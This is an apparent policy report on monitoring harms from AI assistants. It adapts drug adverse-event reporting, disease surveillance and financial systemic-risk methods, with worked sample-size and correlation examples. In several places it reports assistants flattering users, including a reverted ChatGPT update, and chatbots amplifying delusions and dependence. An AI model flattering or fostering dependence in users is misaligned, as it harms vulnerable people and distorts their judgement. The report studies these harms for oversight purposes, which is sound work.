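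One entry in the OECD monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, shows how hard it is to count cases. It combines dozens of articles from the last days of December 2025, several of which retell the same Wall Street Journal story about dozens of patients. An AI system wrote the summary and classified the articles, which include a notice of a job at OpenAI and a guide to new ChatGPT features. The monitor counts all these patients as one incident, so the number of entries is almost no help in estimating how many people were harmed. The number of articles mostly reflects how widely the press repeated the story.

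Other collections come closer to individual cases. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (2026) describes the Human Line Project, which publishes stories of chatbot harm from the public and the media. Reiter notes that most people have never heard of it or of the AI Incident Database. For their *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances and Ramos searched news and academic databases for harms ranging from suicide to addiction, and they call the result "necessarily anecdotal". It also mixes events in people's lives with tests in which a researcher posed as a patient, which a monitoring body would have to separate.

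All these collections are useful for learning what can go wrong, but none has the standard form, coding or duplicate removal that would let an analyst calculate a meaningful ratio.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a system closer to drug monitoring, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences, the organisation in charge combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

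Dai and colleagues illustrate the need for a reporting system with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples online, many of them funny or alarming, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but no comparably decisive response followed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these cases were harder to fix, but suspect that the format also mattered, because a long account of one family's crisis looked like an isolated tragedy while thousands of similar posts looked like a fault in the product.

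Combining reports is a separate task from answering them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. An AI provider that answered every complaint about dependence could still miss a steady rise in the number of those complaints.

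Dai and colleagues tie each reporting system to a specific AI system, because specific findings are easier to act on. To detect cross-provider effects, one reporting system would have to cover multiple assistants. A provider that runs its own scheme can check reports against its records and fix the product, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside body could collect reports on all assistants with one form, but it would see less of each product and have no power to change it. Dai and colleagues also warn that many outside projects close when their funding ends.

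A common form would have an advantage over any provider's records because it could list every assistant the person uses, as reports on medicines already list several drugs for one patient. The hypothetical user of four assistants would then appear as one case listing all four.

### Adapting Yellow Card to chatbots

Another option is to extend an existing scheme. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting Yellow Card to record mental-health harms linked to AI. Clinicians would identify cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to find causes and fix models, and regulators would check that the fixes were made.

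Yellow Card already accepts reports about software and AI, but only when they are medical devices. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives dangerous responses from AI therapy chatbots as an example of what manufacturers of such devices must report. General-purpose assistants mostly don't count as medical devices, and neither do some mental-health apps, which are classed as wellbeing or lifestyle products instead, according to NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*. This leaves a large gap, since every case of severe harm identified in *AI and mental healthcare*, a 2025 briefing for the UK Parliament, involved a general companion chatbot never intended for mental-health purposes.

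The scheme would also need an agreed definition of a case. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that people use "AI psychosis" for anything from a delusion to ordinary heavy use, and recommend that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with direct experience settle on a working definition. They also want clinicians to ask patients which assistants they use, for how long and how late at night, how attached they feel, and what happens when they stop. Drug reviewers similarly check whether a reaction ends when the patient stops the medicine.

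*Digital Adverse Events*, a proposal from psychiatry, offers a broader category that includes emotional dependence and social withdrawal as well as delusions. It would classify each event by symptom type, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. It calls the systematic study of such events "digital psychopathovigilance". An event qualifies if it follows the use of a digital system, whether or not the system caused it. This suits early monitoring, when requiring proof of causation would exclude most reports, but the total could not be used as a count of harms caused by AI.

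### Under-reporting, publicity and missing denominators

Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that voluntary schemes miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions. The share may well be higher for harms from AI assistants. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025, *Digital Mental Health Technology*) spoke to 200 people for an MHRA study, including users of mental-health apps, teenagers and professionals. Most users said that if an app seemed to harm them, they would just stop using it. They doubted they could separate its effects from everything else in their lives, and some would blame themselves. One participant called complaining "a hard thing to do if you were in a bad place". Nobody named Yellow Card unprompted as the place to report.

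Many participants thought of these apps as low-risk, and people may be even less likely to expect side effects from a general-purpose assistant. Dependence is another obstacle to reporting, because the people most affected may not see a problem or may fear losing access, so reports from relatives and clinicians are especially valuable. Participants strongly favoured a reporting route inside the app, with a single channel for good and bad experiences. Providers could add one cheaply, but the reports would also need to go straight to the monitoring body.

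Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report the rest. Some laws already require companies to report certain incidents. Gailmard and colleagues also stress legal protection for people who report. American pilots who report safety problems to NASA's confidential scheme receive some immunity from penalties, but the AI Incident Database offers no formal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favours such reporting and suggests that existing regulators could act on much of what these reports reveal.

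Under-reporting does not change a reporting ratio if people report the same share of cases, say one in twenty, for every product and complaint, because the missing reports cancel out. Publicity distorts the ratio more because it increases reports of particular complaints about particular products. In the example of assistants with memory, suppose a television documentary doubles the reports of dependence on them from 60 to 120 and changes nothing else. The PRR rises from 3.0 to about 5.2, although no more people are dependent.

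A monitoring body can limit how much publicity distorts its data by recording when the harm began as well as when the report arrived, and whether the reporter is a user, a relative, a doctor or a lawyer. With Vioxx, both details would have shown that the later surge in reports came from publicity. Labels that spread through the news are a subtler problem. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may start to interpret their experiences through a term they first met online or in conversation with a chatbot.

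Neither precaution supplies a denominator. Au Yeung and colleagues note the lack of data on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That number is far larger than the dozens of cases in the press, but it would include people who were already ill and people the classifier flagged by mistake, so dividing the press cases by it would not give a reporting rate.

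Medical records are a more reliable source. Reiter describes a Danish study of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 that found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use, in fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. This, too, is probably an undercount, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone mentioned it. Adjusting counts for changes in use and for late reports is a task for population monitoring.

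### Effects that have no cases

Case reports can work only for harms that can be identified in a particular person. Dependence is one such harm, because someone may try to cut down, fail, and lose sleep or friends as a result. A clinician can interview that person and see what happens after a month without the assistant. Delusions can also be identified in individuals, as can some harms to non-users, such as a spouse whose partner left on a chatbot's advice.

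Smaller effects on many people are harder to report. If assistants made the average user spend ten minutes less with friends each week, hardly anyone would notice, and those who did would have little reason to blame the assistant.

Polarization produces hardly any cases to report, because it is a property of groups. A woman might report that her brother became hostile to his family after months of political conversations with a chatbot, and a reviewer could investigate that as a possible case of radicalization. But a thousand such reports could come from a country whose voters were, on average, moving closer together. In the earlier example of voters drifting towards the assistants' position on taxes, nobody suffered an injury they could report, so only repeated measurement of the whole population would reveal the change.

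## Measuring the population, as disease surveillance does

Epidemiologists can estimate how common a disease is without finding every case. *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes how the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu. Each week, about 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers report their total number of visits and how many were for flu-like illness. The percentage of visits for flu-like illness does not rise just because clinics are busier. In the 2024–25 season, providers reported more than 124 million visits in total.

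The CDC compares this percentage with a baseline, which was 3.1% for the 2025–26 season. The baseline is the average for weeks with little flu in the three previous seasons, plus two standard deviations, so ordinary fluctuations rarely exceed it. Regional baselines range from 2.0% to 4.5%, and the agency advises against judging a region by the national figure. It can also check the clinics' data against other sources. About 83% of emergency departments send it data, often within a day, and some 400 laboratories report how many samples tested positive for the virus.

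### Defining a case

The clinics count a patient as having a flu-like illness if they have a temperature of at least 37.8°C (100°F) and a cough or sore throat. This case definition is crude and includes other infections, but staff in every clinic can apply it the same way. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of a training course, stresses having a clear, functional definition of whatever an agency tracks. Changing the definition can change the figures. Until the 2021–22 season, clinics left out patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. Clinics now include these patients, which would raise the percentage even if no more people fell ill.

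Definitions of harm from AI assistants are much less settled, as the loose use of "AI psychosis" shows. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) describes how the psychiatrist John Torous and his co-authors classify these cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, and an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms. It is a co-author if it encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Someone developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably have fallen ill without it. A monitoring body would overstate the harm caused by AI if it counted this person as a case.

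The breadth of the definition also matters. In a 2026 study of publicly available AI conversations, summarised by Epocrates, McBain and colleagues distinguish crisis conversations, clinically framed ones and broader emotional use. They call for standardized reporting so that researchers can follow changes as models and company policies evolve. For dependence, a monitoring body could use the earlier indicator of impairment combined with failed attempts to cut down, which does not require a diagnosis.

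### Sentinel clinics

The flu clinics are an example of sentinel surveillance, in which a few selected sites report cases. According to Oregon State University's *Surveillance*, agencies use this method when they need high-quality data but cannot afford to cover the whole population. A monitoring body could recruit a few dozen family practices, psychiatric clinics and student counselling services to ask every new patient the same questions about AI assistants.

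One German hospital clinic has shown that this kind of measurement is practical. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked new psychotherapy patients there whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 30.1% had. Among the users who answered a question about personal crises, 61.4% had turned to a chatbot during one, and two-thirds of those had not found it helpful.

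Another 236 patients skipped the main question. Diel and colleagues used these patients' age, sex and diagnoses to predict that 29.5% of them were users, almost the same share as among those who answered. This is reassuring, but the prediction would not reveal whether people had skipped the question because they were embarrassed about using a chatbot.

The German question measures only exposure, and for only one purpose. To track harm, clinics would also need to ask about recent use of any kind and its effects on daily life. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* covers why patients use AI, their attachment to it, their sense of reality, risk, and effects on functioning. To provide a denominator, clinics would have to report answers from all patients, including those who never use an assistant.

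### Questions in health and election surveys

Clinics miss people who never seek care, so health agencies also survey random samples of the population. *By the Numbers* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2026) cites an estimate that 13.1% of young Americans have sought mental health advice from AI, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. Asking the same questions every year would show whether these figures are rising.

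The cheapest approach is to add questions to existing surveys. A national health survey may already ask about sleep, depression and time with friends. It would need only a few more questions, asking which assistants people used in the past 28 days, for how long, for what main purpose, and whether they tried to cut down and failed. An election survey that already asks people to rate the parties could add a question about how often they discuss politics with an assistant. Earlier rounds of these surveys, from before chatbots were common, provide a baseline for the outcomes. The new questions should come last, so that thinking about chatbots doesn't influence people's answers about their mood or politics.

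### How many people a survey needs

Suppose 1.0% of users are dependent one year and 1.1% the next. In a country with 100 million users, that is 100,000 more people. A monitoring body wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a 5% significance level). A common approximation for the number of people needed in each year's survey is:

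n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two shares (0.0105) and d is their difference (0.001). Each survey needs 16 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 ÷ 0.000001, or about 166,000 people. The 16 is rounded up from 15.7, which would give about 163,000. Detecting a larger change takes far fewer people.

| Rise from 1.0% to | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 166,000 |
| 1.2% | 44,000 |
| 1.5% | 7,900 |
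| 2.0% | 2,400 |

If every respondent used assistants, two surveys the size of Pew's (5,119 people each) could reliably detect a rise from 1.0% to a little over 1.6%, but not a smaller rise.

Interviewing the same people twice requires a smaller sample. If 0.3% of them become dependent between interviews and 0.2% recover, the share who are dependent again rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, but about 39,000 people are enough to detect the change. However, some will drop out, and those in difficulty may be the most likely to do so.

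Measuring polarization takes smaller samples because each respondent gives a score instead of a yes or no. For averages, the formula becomes n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ d². If the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party has a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a two-point change in the average takes about 3,600 people per survey.

Larger samples reduce random error, but they do not correct for differences in who responds. Suppose half of those invited take part in the first year, and in the second year the rate rises to 55% among dependent people only. The measured share would rise from 1.0% to 1.1% although the true share had not changed. Surveying a million people would only make this false increase look more certain.

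### Searching health records

Health records already cover millions of people, and researchers can search them for mentions of chatbots. The Danish study mentioned earlier used records from the psychiatric services of a region with about 1.4 million inhabitants. The researchers searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note and agreed on the 38 cases of possible harm. Eleven of these involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

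The study cannot show how common the harm is. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would miss a patient who mentioned only Replika or Claude. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes, while 30.1% of the German patients reported using one when asked. This gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that most chatbot use goes unrecorded in patients' notes, even though the German data are more recent and come from a different kind of clinic. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reports that some patients disclose their chatbot use but not what they told the chatbot.

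The study also cannot show that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without using them. Mentions of possible harm increased over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, the study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news but did not see one in his clinic. Both could be right if cases are under-recorded but still rare.

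An American study had similar difficulties. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot, so a keyword count would have wrongly included them. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, and the chatbot's most common role was amplifier.

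Most of the AI psychosis cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the study highlights that model's more flattering manner. But about 23 of the 40 months searched also came after the release, so most cases would have come then even at a constant rate. Use of chatbots and publicity about them also grew over the same period.

Records would be more useful if they included exposure to AI. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record for each use of a medical AI tool, including the model version, its output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. In a Swiss intensive care unit, such records showed that 16.5% of one tool's alarms came in the first hour after admission, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. The log covers tools used in health care, so it would not include a patient's conversations with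 ChatGPT at home. Adding a field to patients' records for the AI assistants they use could partly fill that gap.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent months usually look better than they were because some reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting. Suppose a monitoring body has received 60 reports of harms that began in October, and 40% of reports had arrived by this stage in the past. It would expect 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 reports in total. The correction assumes that delays stay the same. If publicity has made people report faster, so that 60% have already arrived, the true total is 100 and the estimate is 50% too high.

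### Six phases of incident emergence

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to apply these methods to the AI Incident Database. They corrected the counts for late reports, divided them by a measure of exposure, and then used Google search data to remove increases that media attention could explain. They then used simple rules to assign each type of incident to one of six phases, based on the level and direction of its adjusted rate.

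| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity |
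| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

Abraham and colleagues chose phases because governments often have to act before they have precise rates, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A rare harm may only need monitoring, while one that is spreading quickly needs immediate investigation. A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

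### Testing the method on self-driving cars

The researchers could use self-driving cars to check the results because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to declare how many miles their cars drive. This meant they could compare the database, which relies largely on the news, with official collision counts and mileage. They analysed 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, which had led to 565 reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days.

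The database was a poor guide to the official record. The phases derived from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. When the company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the database rose slightly in the following months because of the extra press coverage.

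The database held 39 incidents against an official mileage of 23.4 million, or 1.67 per million miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, the raw count was flat while the rate per mile fell. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California, while the mileage covers only California. The rules still classified self-driving cars as in "rapid expansion" in February 2025 because the raw count had recently risen.

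The researchers then tried interpreting the database themselves, without the official figures. They removed Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and read the remaining reports. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is weak evidence for expert judgement, because the researchers had already analysed the official record and no independent panel took part. They also acknowledge that the turning points reflect changes in how widely companies deployed the cars, not in how dangerous the cars were.

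### Deepfakes and the case for expert judgement

Nobody keeps an official count of deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake images, audio and video. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for exposure, they used the number of stars given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved the weight of each star every two years. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the exposure-adjusted figures rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

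These results depend heavily on the analysts' choices. When Abraham and colleagues let the algorithm divide the data into five periods instead of three, the main jump came in January 2023, along with the surge in raw counts. In the last eight months, incidents reached a record 13.2 a month, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether the risk had really fallen. Their six-phase rules labelled the years since March 2022 "endemic and mitigated", while a simpler three-phase version labelled them "endemic unmitigated". They preferred the second label because they knew of no measure that had structurally reduced the risk.

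They conclude that a panel of experts should decide on the phase, with the model's output as one source of evidence. Experts can recognise when a company has entered or left a market, and they know whether anyone can respond. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018, but no company can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have already copied. Most AI assistants could be suspended as Uber's tests were, because identifiable companies run them, but models that people download and run at home would be hard to recall.

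A panel would need to explain its decisions carefully, because the public may treat them as more certain than they are. In early 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

For AI assistants, the closest equivalent to California's mileage would be hours of use by age group and purpose. Surveys can estimate this, but people may misremember their use, and the providers' records are more precise.

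### Where the comparison with disease fails

A crude definition of flu works because laboratories can check how many patients who fit it have the virus. No laboratory test can show whether a chatbot contributed to someone's depression. Clinicians have no agreed diagnosis for such harms either, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already cover some cases of "AI psychosis". New diagnoses can take years to gain acceptance. Gaming disorder entered the International Classification of Diseases in 2018, after American psychiatrists had listed a similar condition for further study. Until a diagnosis involving assistants is accepted, estimates will depend on which questions researchers choose to ask.

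AI assistants also change too often for a yearly survey to track. An assistant can change from month to month under the same name, and two people may use different versions on the same day, so a survey question about the past three months may cover several versions. Laboratories track changes in flu viruses by sequencing samples throughout the season and comparing them with reference viruses. The monitoring body could similarly keep a dated list of versions and run the same test conversations on every major assistant each month.

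Finally, flu has a quiet season from which the CDC can calculate a baseline, while people use assistants all year. Comparing users with non-users is also becoming harder. If the share of adults who do not use assistants falls from 50% to 10%, a survey of 10,000 people will include 1,000 non-users instead of 5,000, and they will probably be less like everyone else. A monitoring body should therefore start collecting data on non-users soon, and record how much users rely on assistants so that it can still compare light and heavy use when almost everyone uses an assistant.

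## Watching for shared weaknesses, as financial regulators do

Case reports and population surveys detect harm that has already happened. Financial regulators also look for weaknesses that many institutions share, hoping to act before those weaknesses cause losses. A monitoring body could do the same with AI assistants and might find a shared fault before its effects appear in case reports or surveys.

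### How safe banks can make a fragile system

Suppose three banks can invest in three assets, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, independently of the others. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Now suppose each bank spreads its money evenly over the three assets and fails only if at least two of them collapse. Each bank's risk falls to 2.8%, but because the banks now hold the same assets, they fail together, and the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. An inspector who examined one bank at a time would see the fall in each bank's risk but miss the rise in the risk that all three fail.

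*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* analyses this conflict between the safety of each bank and that of the system. In the model in *Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012), banks have an incentive to diversify even when doing so leaves depositors as a group worse off.

Banks also lend to each other, so one failure can leave others short of money. And they react to trouble in similar ways. When prices fall, a bank may sell assets to reduce its risk, which pushes prices down further and leads other banks to sell. In *CoVaR*, a study of how to measure systemic risk, Adrian and Brunnermeier consider such indirect effects more important than the contracts between firms. They add that several small institutions can be "systemic as a herd".

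Sometimes risk builds up because nobody sees the total. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 after using several banks to make large bets on the same few shares. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, and each had full records only of its own dealings with the firm. Similarly, if a user split three hours a day between four providers' assistants, each provider would have full records only of the time spent with its own.

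### What financial monitors collect

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and it tracks lending by firms other than banks. Some proposals for AI governance take it as a model, though it has no legal power over its members. National supervisors use a hub at the Bank for International Settlements to pool confidential data on the largest banks' lending and funding, under an agreement that limits who may see the data.

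The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) relies mostly on data that other authorities already hold. It normally receives totals that do not identify individual firms, and it must give reasons when it asks for more detail.

Congress created the US Office of Financial Research (OFR) in 2010, along with the council of senior regulators it supports (Kutler, 2026, *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*). Levies on large financial companies fund the OFR. It collects some data itself and, according to the U.S. Treasury, also runs a shared computing environment where staff from the council's member agencies can analyse each other's datasets for projects the council has approved.

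The OFR recently expanded its data on repos, which are short-term loans in which the borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back. Regulators already had data on about $7 trillion of these loans, but little on those that two firms arrange directly, without a clearing house. The OFR began collecting these transactions from brokers in December 2024 and from other firms in May 2025, which added more than $5 trillion. *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected* describes this as a large surprise, but FindKnowDo's *OFR Researchers Size U.S. Repo Market at $12.6 Trillion* puts the whole market only about $700 billion above earlier estimates. Either way, regulators had been relying on estimates for a large part of the market they were supposed to watch. AI has a comparable gap, because no complete public record shows which products run on which models.

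### How stress tests work

A stress test estimates whether banks would survive an imagined crisis. The regulator writes a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. The regulator or the banks then estimate each bank's losses. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and €10 billion of capital, the money that absorbs losses. If the scenario costs it €6 billion, its capital falls to 4% of its original loans. If the minimum is 4.5%, the regulator may tell the bank to raise more capital or pay smaller dividends. Because every bank faces the same scenario, the results also show whether many banks would be weak at once.

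A stress test reveals only the weaknesses that its scenario covers. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a state rescue that October. In the most severe American scenario for 2022, interest rates stayed low, but in reality they rose sharply. The resulting bond losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, though that bank was not yet part of the tests.

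### CoVaR, a measure of systemic risk

Adrian and Brunnermeier start from value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank exceeds only rarely, for example in one week out of 20. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a given state. The bank's contribution to systemic risk is:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the bank is in distress − CoVaR when the bank is in its median state

A bank is in "distress" here when its loss equals its own VaR. In an invented example, the system's one-in-20 loss is 4% when bank A is having a typical week and 9% when A is in distress, so A's ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. Bank B may take bigger risks than A but have a ΔCoVaR of only 1 point, because other firms rarely have large losses when B does. The measure does not show why losses coincide. Bank A may cause the other firms' losses, or it may hold the same assets as they do.

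Adrian and Brunnermeier's method has no direct counterpart for AI assistants. They used weekly share prices from 1971 to 2013, which put every firm's losses on one scale. Harm to users has no market price, and a provider's shares could rise while its users became more dependent. Studying rare events also requires a long record. If a bank's shares traded throughout that period, the worst 5% of its weeks would give about 110 observations. For an indicator measured quarterly, such as failed attempts to cut down on use, the worst 5% of five years' results would be a single quarter. A monitoring body can still check whether bad results at different providers coincide, but it will need tests designed for that purpose.

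### Missed warnings and ignored ones

Financial monitoring has a mixed record. In April 2006, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported a growing recognition that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. Many of those investors turned out to hold similar mortgage-linked securities. The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had warned in a 2005 paper that financial innovation might be making a severe crisis more likely. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

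Better measures might have helped. Systemic risk tends to build up in calm periods, when share prices show little sign of it, so Adrian and Brunnermeier also built a forward-looking ΔCoVaR from features such as a firm's size and borrowing. Calculated from data up to the end of 2006, this measure would have predicted more than a third of the differences between institutions during the 2007–09 crisis. But they made this forecast in hindsight, since the first version of their paper appeared only on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

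In other cases, regulators saw a problem, but too little was done to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. In 2016, the ESRB warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later, it judged that several of them had still not done enough.

Funding can also shrink as memories of a crisis fade. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reports that the Office of Financial Research's workforce halved in 2025 and faced a further 30% cut.

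### What assistants have in common

Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models can pick up the same errors and omissions. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to overlook the same little-known brands but recommend different brands. It suggests that the models rely on the same web sources but that later training gives them different preferences.

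Different products may also run on the same base model, a general-purpose model that companies adapt for particular uses. A business that switches suppliers to reduce its risk may gain nothing if both suppliers use that model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that individual firms cannot see this shared dependency on their own.

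Tuning methods are another common factor. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and if raters everywhere like to hear that they are right, each company may independently train its assistant to flatter. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping tuning methods, similar architectures and similar training goals among the explanations for why models resemble each other.

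Commercial incentives can lead AI providers to make similar changes, much as banks can react in correlated ways. If one provider's warmer, more talkative assistant wins subscribers, its rivals have a reason to make theirs warmer too. Each change may look harmless in the data of the company that made it, but together the changes may leave users who want a more reserved assistant unable to find one.

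Similarity can be good, as it would be if every assistant discouraged self-harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider the case where a single algorithm makes all the decisions in a field such as hiring. They conclude that this is less of a problem than critics suppose, and doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. A monitoring body therefore has to show both that a tendency is shared and that it is harmful.

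### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A monitoring body could look for such matches to find shared models that companies have not disclosed.

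Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of this difference is legitimate, because some applicants were less suitable.

Part of the agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions, since even unrelated models will tend to get the same hard questions wrong. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) adjusted for difficulty on similar data, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI models, the method attributed shared mistakes to hard questions, and the models appeared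 unrelated. The correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether the shared mistakes came from hard questions or from similarities between the models. The distinction matters for finding the cause, but less for users, who get the same wrong answer everywhere in either case.

The correlation also depends heavily on the task, so a monitoring body would need a separate estimate for each kind of question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 on forecasting questions, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated across 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among eight other models. On matters of opinion, *Conformity Generates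 Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models leaned in the same direction, especially if they came from the same family.

It is unclear whether models are becoming more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, gave 18 models 279 open-ended prompts and compared the answers on 25 measures, from content to punctuation. The models mostly said similar things in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, models in five families became individually more repetitive with successive releases. But differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, which a single similarity score would not have shown.

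### Why five providers may be little better than one

Suppose N providers have equal numbers of users, and each provider's errors on some kind of question have variance σ². If the errors of any two providers have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error across all users is:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding providers shrinks the provider-specific part, (1 − ρ)/N, because those errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't change the shared part, ρ. With five providers, the variance is 0.20σ² if their errors are independent and 0.84σ² if ρ is 0.8, which is a little above the average ρ in the forecasting study.

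| Providers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.87σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.52σ² | 0.84σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.46σ² | 0.82σ² |

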